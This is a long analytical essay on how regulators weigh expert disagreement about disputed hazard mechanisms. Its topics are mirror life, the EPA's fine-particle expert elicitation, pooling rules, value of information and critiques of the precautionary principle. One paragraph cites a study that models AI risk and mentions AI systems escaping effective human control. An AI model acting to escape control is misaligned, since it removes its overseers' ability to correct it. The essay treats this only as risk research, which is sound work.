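Official assessments have mostly supported the warning about mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded, in a brief that UNU quotes, that mirror life could in some scenarios "pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". UNESCO has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Some private funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not fund research leading to such cells.

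There is much less binding law. The American policy withholds federal money but does not outlaw privately funded work, and Huxiu reported that no government had passed a law against making mirror life as of September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises before any regulation of the technologies that lead towards mirror bacteria.

Few scientists are asking for permission to build a mirror bacterium now, so banning the organism would block little research. The current dispute is over whether to stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that make proteins, and Adamala thinks that once a mirror version exists, the remaining steps to a mirror organism will be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, replies that a living mirror organism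 is far beyond present science and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous, yet at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

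## How can experts be asked whether a mechanism exists?

Saccharin stayed on the American list of suspected carcinogens in 1997 after an expert panel voted four to three to keep it there. The vote doesn't show whether the three dissenters were nearly persuaded or thought the case for listing it absurd, or what finding would have changed either side's mind. Regulators mostly learn what experts think from committees like this one, whose reports contain only what the members could agree to sign.

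Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities, with their reasons. It grew out of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. But people who repeatedly see the group's answer tend to move towards it even if they have learned nothing new, which is a serious defect if the regulator wants to know how much experts disagree. Many later methods keep the answers private but don't seek consensus.

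The EPA tried this in 2006 with fine particles, a disputed cause of death. These particles are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. Long-term studies of large groups of Americans had found higher death rates in cities with dirtier air, but such an association can have other explanations. Whether the particles caused the deaths mattered a great deal, because avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetary benefits in the agency's main analyses of its clean-air rules. The consulting firm Industrial Economics interviewed 12 experts for the agency and described the method and results in the EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006).

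### Choosing the experts

The choice of experts can strongly influence the answer. A panel on a disputed mechanism needs people from every discipline whose members claim expertise on it, because they trust different evidence. Epidemiologists study who dies, while toxicologists study what a substance does to tissue, and either group may consider the other's data secondary.

To limit its own influence, Industrial Economics counted publications on air pollution and health and asked the 32 most prolific authors to nominate experts. Twenty-five replied. The nine people chosen this way were mostly epidemiologists, so the EPA obtained ten more names from the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation. The firm invited those ten in random order until three had accepted. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician.

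*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises the comments of six outside reviewers, who praised the study. Some wanted more toxicologists on the panel, and Warner North wanted at least one well-known sceptic. Douglas Crawford-Brown thought the nomination process might look like leaving the sceptics off a climate panel, because researchers who find no effect are less likely to get their results published and so to be nominated.

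This criticism is fair, and the EPA's own pilot study gives it some support. In 2003 and 2004 the same firm interviewed five experts, three of whom put the probability that long-term exposure causes deaths at 40 to 50 percent. In 2006, 10 of the 12 experts put it at 90 percent or more. The EPA attributes the change mainly to new research but accepts that the different panel may have contributed. The panels were too small to separate the two explanations. A panel can show which positions competent people defend, and why, but not what share of the profession holds each one.

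### A question that could be settled

Analysts use the "clairvoyance test" to check whether somebody who knew everything could answer a question without asking for clarification. "Are fine particles dangerous?" fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know the concentration and who was exposed. The EPA asked experts by what percentage yearly deaths among American adults would fall if the average concentration fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. The EPA's *Elicitation Protocol* (2006), the script for the interviews, added several pages of conditions. For example, experts had to assume that concentrations were between 4 and 30 micrograms, and that every chemical component of the particles fell by the same proportion.

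The team spent 16 months on the protocol, but some experts still found its question about causation unclear. The team asked for the probability that reducing exposure, at the levels Americans then experienced, would change the number of deaths. Some experts asked, "causal at what concentration?" Others noticed that, because engines and power stations emit gases along with particles, the question could be about whether particles contribute to deaths at all, or whether they cause all the deaths that researchers attribute to them. Expert D (the EPA identified its experts only by letter) thought a contribution very likely and full responsibility very unlikely, and gave his probability for a contribution. Expert K, the panel's strongest doubter, seems to have answered at least partly about full responsibility, so some of the gap between him and the rest may come from the wording.

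The experts asked to see a revised question. The team reviewed the original and decided it was clear enough, which seems inconsistent with what the experts had told them. A question about a mechanism should name the step in dispute, the people and dose concerned, and what observation would count as a yes. For formaldehyde, the question might be whether breathing 0.3 ppm over a working life causes any additional mutations in the lining of the nose. Toxicologists can't yet measure that, but they would at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

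### Asking for two numbers

In a good elicitation, an expert who doubts a mechanism separately estimates the probability that the mechanism exists and the size of the effect if it does. If the effect can occur only through that mechanism, multiplying the two estimates gives the expected effect.

Expert G was 70 percent sure that fine particles cause deaths. If they do, he thought, removing one microgram would cut deaths by about 1 percent, and he was 90 percent confident that the figure lay between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. Combining these answers gives an expected cut of 0.7 percent. A colleague who was certain that particles cause deaths and expected a cut of 0.7 percent would report the same number. But the two disagree about how likely it is that particles cause deaths, and different research would change their estimates. A convincing experiment on the mechanism would raise Expert G's estimate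 to 1 percent or lower it to zero, but would not change his colleague's.

The merged figure also depends on whether the analyst reports the mean or the median. Expert K gave the causal link a probability of 35 percent, and thought that if it existed, the cut at higher concentrations would be about 0.7 percent. His mean estimate is therefore about 0.25 percent, but his median is zero because he thought particles probably have no effect. Neither figure alone describes his view that the effect is probably zero but might be substantial.

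The EPA let each expert choose how to account for doubts about causation. Five built their doubts into a single range of estimates, and seven gave estimates that assumed the link was causal. The team had planned to multiply these seven experts' estimates by their probabilities that the link was causal and show everyone the results, but several experts objected when they saw them. One said he could not put his doubts about causation out of his mind while estimating the size of the effect, so multiplying would count them twice. Another suspected that the two judgements were not independent, in which case multiplying them would be wrong. The team left the combined results out of its report.

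The reviewers also disagreed about whether to split the judgement. John Evans preferred not to. David Stieb wanted the two parts kept separate because the experts had interpreted them inconsistently. Crawford-Brown suggested asking some experts for both the split and unsplit judgements and comparing them, which would have shown whether the experts were really separating the two parts. Stieb's approach is safer for a dispute about mechanism, because an analyst can combine the two numbers later but cannot recover them from a combined figure.

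### From private estimates to revision

Before the interviews, the experts received a briefing book and more than 150 papers. Most also attended a one-day workshop. For each topic, one expert presented the evidence and two others criticised it. Everyone therefore started from much the same material, including work from outside their own fields.

Each expert then spent about eight hours with two interviewers, one a specialist in elicitation and the other in air pollution. The interviewers asked about biological mechanisms and possible errors in the studies before asking for numbers. They asked for evidence against each expert's position as well as for it. For the size of the effect, they tried to start with the extremes, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Software graphed each expert's estimates as he gave them and converted them into deaths per year,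 which he could compare with deaths from smoking.

In June 2006 the experts met again and saw everyone's results, identified by letter. The organisers told them that consensus was not the aim and that each could revise his answers privately if he gave reasons. Expert E raised his probability of a causal link from 95 to 99 percent after a colleague pointed out that "no effect" meant not even a tiny one. Expert L kept his at 99 percent for higher concentrations but cut it to 75 percent for those of 10 micrograms or less, where data were scarce. Expert K heard the majority's arguments and kept his best estimate at 35 percent, though he now thought it could be as low as 5. Expert A kept his figures but relabelled them as including his doubts about causation, which suggests that he had never clearly separated those doubts from the rest of his estimate.

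Discussion has benefits, but Stieb pointed out that a persuasive expert can sway others with a bad argument, and some research suggests that talking to each other makes experts more overconfident. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in 2018, is designed to limit these risks. Experts make a private estimate, see the others' estimates without names, discuss the differences, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine only the second estimates.

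Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They divide an attack into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. They hope to extend the method to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control with no clear way to regain it. These questions suit cyberattacks because nobody doubts that cyberattacks happen, but they would suit a disputed mechanism less well. An expert who thinks a step is either impossible or quite likely has no sensible "most likely value" to give, and a wide range would look like ordinary vagueness. The organisers would first need to ask whether the step can happen at all.

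### What the twelve experts answered

Most of the EPA's experts were nearly certain about the cause but much less certain about the size of the effect. The table gives their final answers for higher concentrations of particles. The last column shows whether the estimate in the previous column already includes the expert's doubts about causation.

| Expert | Probability that the link is causal | Range he considered plausible | Median cut in deaths per microgram removed | Doubt about cause included? |
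|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 100% | 1.1% | Yes |
| C | 99% | 99% | 1.2% | Yes |
| J | 99% | 80–99% | 0.9% | Yes |
| E | 99% | 80–99% | 2.0% | No |
| L | 99% | 90–100% | 1.0% | No |
| B | 98% | 90–99% | 1.2% | No |
| A | 95% | 70–95.5% | 1.6% | Yes |
| D | 95% | 90–100% | 0.9% | No |
| I | 95% | 80–100% | 1.3% | No |
| H | 90% | 80–95% | 0.7% | Yes |
| G | 70% | 60–80% | 1.0% | No |
| K | 35% | 5–50% | 0.7% | No |

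The experts' reasons are at least as useful as their numbers. The confident majority cited the agreement between different kinds of study, and the fall in deaths after cities such as Dublin cleaned up their air. Many also cited a 2005 experiment by Qinghua Sun and colleagues, in which long exposure to fine particles worsened the clogging of arteries in mice genetically prone to it. This supplied a missing step between inflammation and heart attacks. Experts G and K agreed that the experiment was important but doubted that the mice, or the exposures, represented people breathing ordinary city air. Expert K also thought the researchers who studied people might not have fully allowed for smoking and knew too little about what each person had breathed.

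A regulator can see from this what research to fund next, but could not from a bare vote of ten to two. Evidence that the same thing happens in people at ordinary concentrations would address a doubt that both sceptics stated, so it is a plausible crux. Better measurement of each person's exposure would answer another of Expert K's objections.

Some of the precision is probably spurious. One expert thought the causal probabilities were far more exact than the evidence allowed and wanted to replace them with verbal categories, as EFSA did when it called a direct genotoxic mechanism for bisphenol A unlikely. But unless these words are defined, readers can interpret them differently, and some may take "unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance. More worryingly, Crawford-Brown noticed that the experts' ranges for the size of the effect were only slightly wider than the statistical margins of error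 in the original studies, though the ranges were supposed to cover every other source of error as well. He concluded that the experts were overconfident.

### Trees for rival theories

If a dispute involves several steps, an analyst can lay it out as a tree. Each fork is a question, each branch is a possible answer with a probability, and each path from trunk to tip is a complete set of answers. The analyst calculates the risk on each path separately and multiplies the probabilities along the path to get its overall probability.

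John Evans, who later reviewed the EPA study, and his colleagues applied this to disputed cancer mechanisms in two 1994 papers. The formaldehyde paper had forks for how much of the chemical reaches the vulnerable tissue and for how the dose there leads to tumours. It reported the risk for each path and the overall spread. The chloroform paper used the judgements of cancer specialists.

Suppose that at one fork in the tree, a toxicologist gives a 70 percent probability to the view that formaldehyde causes cancer only by killing cells, and 30 percent to the view that it also causes mutations at low doses. Suppose too that lifetime exposure to some low concentration carries no risk on the first view and a risk of three in a thousand on the second. The average risk is 0.9 in a thousand, which does not match the risk under either view. Because the tree keeps both results, a reader can see that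 settling the question would change the estimate to either zero or three in a thousand.

Seismologists call the same device a logic tree and have used it since the 1980s to decide how strong a nuclear power station must be. In the eastern United States large earthquakes are rare, and geologists often disagree about whether an old fault can still move. In one study the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body, put the two-part question to six teams of earth scientists. The teams estimated the probability that each geological feature was active at all and then, assuming it was, how often it would produce earthquakes and how large they would be.

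A rival study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced much higher average estimates of the danger at many of the same sites, partly because one of its five experts on ground shaking gave estimates far above the others'. In 1997 a committee under the physicist Robert Budnitz recommended that experts evaluate every credible theory in the field, including those they reject, instead of arguing for their own. It said the weights on the branches should then represent the views of the whole informed scientific community.

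This makes it harder for one person to dominate the result, and it forces experts to study the other side's case. It also changes what the numbers mean. A weight of 20 percent might mean that an expert thinks a theory has a one in five chance of being true, or that about a fifth of informed opinion supports it. These could be very different for a mechanism that most specialists reject, so a regulator should find out which one the experts meant.

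### Scoring the experts

Some experts judge uncertainty better than others, so treating them all alike seems wasteful. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that analysts test them. Each expert answers the real questions and perhaps ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

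These percentiles create four intervals. Over many questions, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the expert's lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest. Write $p_i$ for these expected shares, $s_i$ for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of seed questions. The calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

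which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Suppose that with ten questions, five true answers fall in each of an expert's middle intervals. She scores about 0.55. A colleague whose ranges are too narrow has three answers below them, three above, and two in each middle interval, so he scores about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow, and therefore how informative, the ranges are, and gives the expert a weight in proportion to the result. Experts below a cut-off receive no weight at all.

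The method works best where experts' predictions can be checked often. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, and when Katherine Walker and colleagues asked specialists to predict benzene levels in the air, measurements showed that the specialists were fairly well calibrated. A disputed mechanism provides few such tests, because experts already know the answer to any similar dispute that has been settled, and the analyst has no answer to check them against if it hasn't. An expert can also be good at estimating concentrations without being good at judging whether a chemical reaches the bone marrow.

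The EPA decided against seed questions because it doubted that anyone could write a set equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. That was reasonable, but the organisers can partly replace seed questions by asking each expert to predict the results of a relevant experiment before they come out. Had the panel met before Sun's team published, its members could have predicted how much faster the arteries of the exposed mice would clog. Such predictions wouldn't settle the dispute, but they would test each side's theory on something it ought to predict, and over several experiments they would build up a track record for each expert.

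### Nine zeros and a 40

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that a mechanism exists. Nine say zero and one says 40 percent. Pooling combines their estimates into a single probability, and the result depends heavily on the rule used to combine them.

The mean is 4 percent. The median, the middle of the ranked answers, is zero. A geometric pool multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the tenth root:

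$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/10}$$

If any expert answers zero, the product of the answers is zero, and so is the geometric pool. The three rules respond differently to small changes in the answers.

| Ten answers | Mean | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 0, one says 40% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 40% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
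| Nine say one in a million, one says 40% | 4% | One in a million | About four in a million |
| Nine say 40%, one says 0 | 36% | 40% | 0 |
| All ten say 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The mean barely changes whether the nine doubters mean "one in a thousand" or "never", because the one expert's 40 percent accounts for almost all of it. One eccentric can therefore have a lot of influence, as the Livermore study found. The median doesn't reflect the minority's view at all, however strong its evidence. The geometric pool changes greatly depending on whether the doubters say one in a thousand or one in a million, although few people can tell such probabilities apart by introspection. If any expert answers zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the other nine say.

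Interviewers should check the zeros before anyone pools them, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero or 100 percent. Few scientists mean that no evidence could change their minds, so an interviewer should ask what finding would. If the answer is "a clear result in monkeys", the expert's probability isn't really zero. Expert F's answer of 100 percent warranted the same question.

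### One figure or twelve?

The EPA's pilot study reported an average of its five experts' judgments. The 2006 study reported each of its 12 experts' judgments separately, after some reviewers of the pilot warned that none of the experts might endorse the average. The team added that it had chosen the panel to cover the range of respected opinion, so weighting the experts equally might give a rare view too much influence or a common one too little.

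Regulators can reasonably ask for a single figure, because a cost-benefit calculation needs one. An official who receives 12 will either combine them by a rule of thumb or pick a favourite, probably without telling anyone. Crawford-Brown therefore thought the EPA should at least merge each expert's two answers before using them. On questions with known answers, a group's average is also usually more accurate than most of its members, because their errors partly cancel out. But averaging works less well when the members rely on the same evidence, as these experts did, and it doesn't show which side is wrong in a dispute over whether a mechanism exists.

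Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, another of the EPA's reviewers, has argued for decades against combining experts' judgments too readily. When he and colleagues questioned health experts about sulphur pollution in the early 1980s, they kept the answers separate. In a 2014 article on the uses and abuses of elicitation, he argued that averaging makes little sense when experts hold different theories of how the world works. He proposed running the whole calculation once for each expert. If every run supports the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, decision-makers need to know that the runs differ, which an average would conceal. Morgan still wanted readers to be able to compare the experts easily, so he asked the EPA to show all 12 in one diagram.

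His approach has little downside, since anyone who needs a pooled figure can still calculate it from the published answers and state how they pooled them. The EPA did something similar in autumn 2006, when it tightened its limit on fine particles. It estimated the yearly benefits in 2020 at about $9 billion to $76 billion, depending largely on which expert's judgement it used, and the yearly cost at about $5.4 billion. The experts still disagreed widely, but on those figures the benefits exceeded the cost even using the most doubtful expert's judgement.

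## How should a regulator decide when expert opinion is split?

When the EPA regulated fine particles, every expert's estimate supported the same decision, but such agreement is rare. When experts disagree about whether a mechanism exists, those who believe in it will usually think the benefits of a restriction far exceed its cost, while the others will think it a waste of money.

One way to decide is to compare expected costs, meaning the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a mechanism, if real, will do €1,000 million of harm, and a restriction would cost €20 million and prevent 70 percent of that harm. Nine experts put the probability that the mechanism exists at zero and a tenth puts it at 40 percent, so the regulator uses the mean, 4 percent.

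Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.04 × 1,000, which is 40. If the regulator restricts, it pays 20 for certain and still faces a 4 percent chance of the remaining harm of 300:

$$20 + 0.04 \times 300 = 32$$

Restricting is better by 8. More generally, it is worthwhile if the credence $p$ is high enough that the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

$$700p > 20, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{20}{700} \approx 2.9\%$$

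The regulator can therefore restrict even while thinking the sceptics are almost certainly right, because the possible harm is so much larger than the cost. But the experts' mean estimate of 4 percent is only just above the break-even point, and a regulator who used the median would not restrict. If the regulator runs the calculation once for each expert, as Granger Morgan proposed, the restriction wastes 20 by nine experts' estimates and saves 260 by the tenth's.

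### What is an answer worth?

Before spending 20 on the restriction, the regulator could ask for more research. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if a question is answered first. If a free, instant and infallible test could show whether the mechanism exists, there would be a 96 percent chance of ruling it out, and the regulator would then spend nothing. There would be a 4 percent chance of confirming it, and the regulator would then restrict, at a total cost of 320. The expected cost with the test is 0.04 × 320, or 12.8, compared with 32 without it. The test is therefore worth 19.2, almost as much as the restriction costs.

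Now suppose that 4 percent is a known failure rate. Everyone accepts the mechanism, engineers have counted failures at thousands of similar plants, and nobody can tell in advance which plant will fail. The expected costs are still 40 and 32, so the regulator should still restrict. But more research is worth nothing, because another study would only find the same 4 percent. The regulator therefore needs to know whether "4 percent" expresses doubt about a single fact, which research could resolve, or the frequency of an accepted event.

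Errors reduce a test's value. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses a real mechanism one time in five, its value drops from 19.2 to about 13.8. A test is also worth little when the credence is far from the break-even point. At a credence of 0.1 percent, even an infallible test is worth only 0.68, because the regulator already planned not to restrict the hazard and was very probably right. As in the cholera dispute, a test settles little unless the experts agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

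### Waiting while the harm builds up

Tests take time, and in the meantime some of the harm may become irreversible. Let $s$ be the share of the harm that the regulator can no longer prevent by the time the result arrives. If the mechanism is real, a regulator who waits loses $1000s$ outright, then pays 20 for the restriction and suffers 30 percent of the rest:

$$1000s + 20 + 300(1-s) = 320 + 700s$$

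There is a 4 percent chance of this, so waiting has an expected cost of

$$0.04 \times (320 + 700s) = 12.8 + 28s$$

This reaches 32, the cost of restricting permanently now, when $s$ is about 0.69, so waiting is better than a permanent restriction unless more than about two thirds of the harm would become irreversible during the test. The prospect of some irreversible harm isn't enough to justify a permanent restriction here, although irreversibility is often treated as decisive. The mechanism probably doesn't exist, and if it doesn't, the restriction would be a waste.

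A provisional measure can do better than either. Suppose that restricting during the test costs 5, and that the regulator pays the other 15 only if the test confirms the mechanism. The expected cost is

$$5 + 0.04 \times (15 + 300) = 17.6$$

This is much less than 32, and it is less than the cost of waiting once $s$ exceeds about 0.17.

| Option | Cost if the mechanism is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost at 4% |
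|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Restrict permanently now | 320 | 20 | 32 |
| Wait for the test | 320 + 700*s* | 0 | 12.8 + 28*s* |
| Restrict provisionally during the test | 320 | 5 | 17.6 |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more later should place extra value on choices they can undo. Someone who cuts down a rainforest loses every other use of it, including uses nobody has thought of yet. But inaction can also be hard to undo. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke point out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

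The provisional measure's advantage depends on the regulator lifting it if the test rules out the mechanism. If there is an even chance that it will stay in force anyway, its expected cost rises to 24.8, and waiting is better when $s$ is below about 0.43. Regulators have a mixed record of lifting such measures. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within four years, but the American warning label on saccharin lasted 23 years.

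American officials faced a similar choice in 1976. A new strain of swine flu, related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The doubt was about how likely an epidemic was, since everyone knew influenza could kill, but the problem of timing was the same. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency report, describes how one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have been a provisional measure, but the head of the Center for Disease Control reportedly rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957, clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. In the terms of the example, he thought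 $s$ was high.

In 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and 40 million people had been vaccinated before the programme stopped in December. The epidemic never came, and vaccinated people were more likely than others to develop Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By the time the programme stopped, the government also had reason to doubt that the virus was dangerous. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, four of whom had only minor symptoms, and an American study in monkeys suggested that it caused mild illness.

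### What the arithmetic leaves out

The swine flu vaccine itself caused harm, but the worked example assumes that a restriction never does. The example also assumes that the test is free, the size of the harm is known, and the 4 percent is accurate. It treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly fifty times as bad as a loss of 20, though a society might never recover from the larger one. It measures illness and money on the same scale, which many people reject on principle, and it doesn't account for who pays and who gets hurt.

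Geistfeld would change the calculation to protect the people who might be hurt, since they often gain nothing from the activity. He thinks scientific uncertainty should not put them at a disadvantage. The regulator should therefore use the risk assessment they would reasonably prefer among those with adequate scientific support, then weigh costs and benefits as usual. In the example, they would prefer the assessment that treats the mechanism as real. The restriction would then be justified at any cost up to 700, even though its expected benefit is only 28 at a credence of 4 percent. That is a large burden on whoever pays, especially if they are workers or patients rather than shareholders.

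### Deciding without probabilities

Many advocates of precaution would object to using the 4 percent at all. They argue that if nobody can say how likely a mechanism is to exist, the regulator should use a rule that doesn't require a probability.

The best-known such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is 1,000 if the regulator does nothing and 320 if it restricts, permanently or provisionally, so under maximin it should restrict, even if the chance that the mechanism existed were one in a billion. Another rule, minimax regret, means choosing the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Doing nothing could fall short by 680, a permanent restriction by 20 and a provisional one by 5. Under this rule the regulator should restrict provisionally, unless hardly any harm would become irreversible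 while it waited.

Maximin and minimax regret can conflict. In Sven Ove Hansson's example, experts disagree about whether iron acetate would save a dying lake. Hansson values the death of the lake at –12 and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water at –5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because treating it could lead to both losses. Minimax regret favours treatment, because withholding a treatment that would have worked makes the outcome 7 worse than it could have been, whereas a useless treatment makes it 5 worse. Hansson prefers maximin as the more cautious rule. But both rules ignore how likely the treatment is to work, and the sensible choice surely depends on that. On these values, treatment is worth trying if its chance of working exceeds about 42 percent.

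The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is unreasonable as a general rule and limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

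Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday case. The worked example might qualify, since the 4 percent estimate is insecure and the cost of 20 is modest. But the restriction still leaves a possible loss of 300. If that is also a catastrophe, maximin doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that conditions like Gardiner's make the decision easy. Almost every rule recommends a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a disaster, so the case doesn't show what to do when the precaution is expensive or might fail. Greg Bognar makes the related point that a regulator who treats the unknown possibilities as equally likely and minimises expected cost will reach the same answer as Gardiner, and can also deal with other cases. Hansson's work supplies the reply that assuming even odds creates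 an illusion of knowledge. That is a good reason not to use Bognar's method for a mechanism that nine experts out of ten reject, but it doesn't answer Steel's objection, and disputes over chemicals have mostly been hard because precaution was expensive.

### A plausible mechanism as the trigger

A regulator could instead ask only whether the evidence is good enough. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle from Steel's book. Under this version, if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists whereby an activity can lead to a catastrophe", the activity must be phased out or significantly restricted.

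This rule suits a dispute about mechanism better than most versions do, because it doesn't require a probability. But the mechanism's plausibility is often what the experts dispute. The rule also takes no account of cost, so it would require a significant restriction whether the restriction cost 20 or 600.

The word "plausible" is essential because a rule that requires precaution against any possible catastrophe can contradict itself. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes this objection by the philosopher Neil Manson, who compares such a rule to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal recommended believing in God as a precaution against eternal suffering. The standard reply is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, for all anyone knows, banning a pesticide might lead through famine to war, so the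 rule would both require the ban and forbid it.

Requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism excludes most invented catastrophes. The requirement doesn't help when the precaution itself could plausibly cause harm, and someone must still decide how plausible a mechanism has to be. Turner and Hartzell point out that a low threshold lets almost anything through, while a high one excludes the uncertain cases that people wanted the precautionary principle for. Philosophers broadly agree that some threshold is needed. Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". The European court's test in *Pfizer* is another such threshold.

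### Can precaution forbid itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader version of Manson's charge in *Regulation* (2002). He wrote that "no reasonable person could object" to weak versions of the precautionary principle, which mean only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Strong versions require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. But regulation creates such risks too, so Sunstein argued that a regulator who followed a strong version consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting.

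The conflict he describes can be real. Nitrites in bacon can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer, but they also keep the bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, from growing. A ban would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that hinders nitrosamines from forming. Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines within a year after monitoring began.

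Alan Randall, an economist, replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel takes Sunstein's charge of contradiction more seriously. He points out that a minimum standard of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction, because the harmful side effects of a precaution may meet the standard too.

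His own answer is that precautions must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly consistent precaution. The regulator first sets a safety target, then adopts the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't rule out the precaution it is used to justify.

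Suppose laboratory experiments support each step by which a pesticide might cause a disaster, while the fear that a ban would cause famine is pure speculation. If speculation is enough evidence, the principle both requires and forbids the ban. If the regulator insists on experimental support, the principle requires the ban and does not forbid it. To block the ban on these grounds, the manufacturer would need evidence of the ban's dangers as good as the evidence against the pesticide, which seems fair.

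But if both dangers have equally good support, no standard of evidence will distinguish between them. The regulator must then find another remedy, as the Department of Agriculture did, or compare the size and likelihood of the two harms. Even a small side risk can change the result. If the permanent restriction in the worked example had a 1 percent chance of causing a separate harm of 1,000, its expected cost would rise from 32 to 42, which is worse than doing nothing.

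### Peterson's proof and its premises

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a proof that precaution cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He wasn't claiming that the rule contradicts itself, as Sunstein did, but that it contradicts other reasonable requirements of choice. Boyer-Kassem sets out the four premises:

- **Precaution.** If two actions could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, and neither chance is negligible, choose the action that is sufficiently less likely to do so.
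- **Dominance.** Do not prefer one action to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** Rank all the actions, without going round in circles.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson showed that these can't all be true, and concluded that precaution is the one to give up.

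Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but disputes the premises. His most convincing objection is that Peterson's definition of precaution compares only the *most likely* fatal outcome of each action. For example, suppose a leaking nuclear plant can be repaired in two ways. One method will kill the repair team if a particular fault is present, which has a 10 percent chance. The other will kill them if any of five other faults is present, each with a 5 percent chance, and only one fault can be present at a time. Under Peterson's definition, the regulator compares 10 percent with 5 percent and chooses the second method. No advocate of precaution would accept that choice, because the second method is two and a half times as likely to kill the team.

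Boyer-Kassem also rejects the Archimedean condition. He argues that calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't make up for it, so Peterson has assumed what his opponents deny. This is correct, but a regulator who held that no saving could justify a slightly higher chance of a fatal outcome could not compare 20 with 700, and would have to accept almost any cost for a tiny reduction in risk.

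Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when nobody has one. This objection is weaker in a dispute about mechanism, because somebody has already described the feared harm and the regulator can list it as uncertain. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule that took every fatal outcome into account would be coherent, but he doesn't claim to have shown that precaution is coherent. Nobody can check his conjecture until someone writes the rule down.

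### Ignoring very small probabilities

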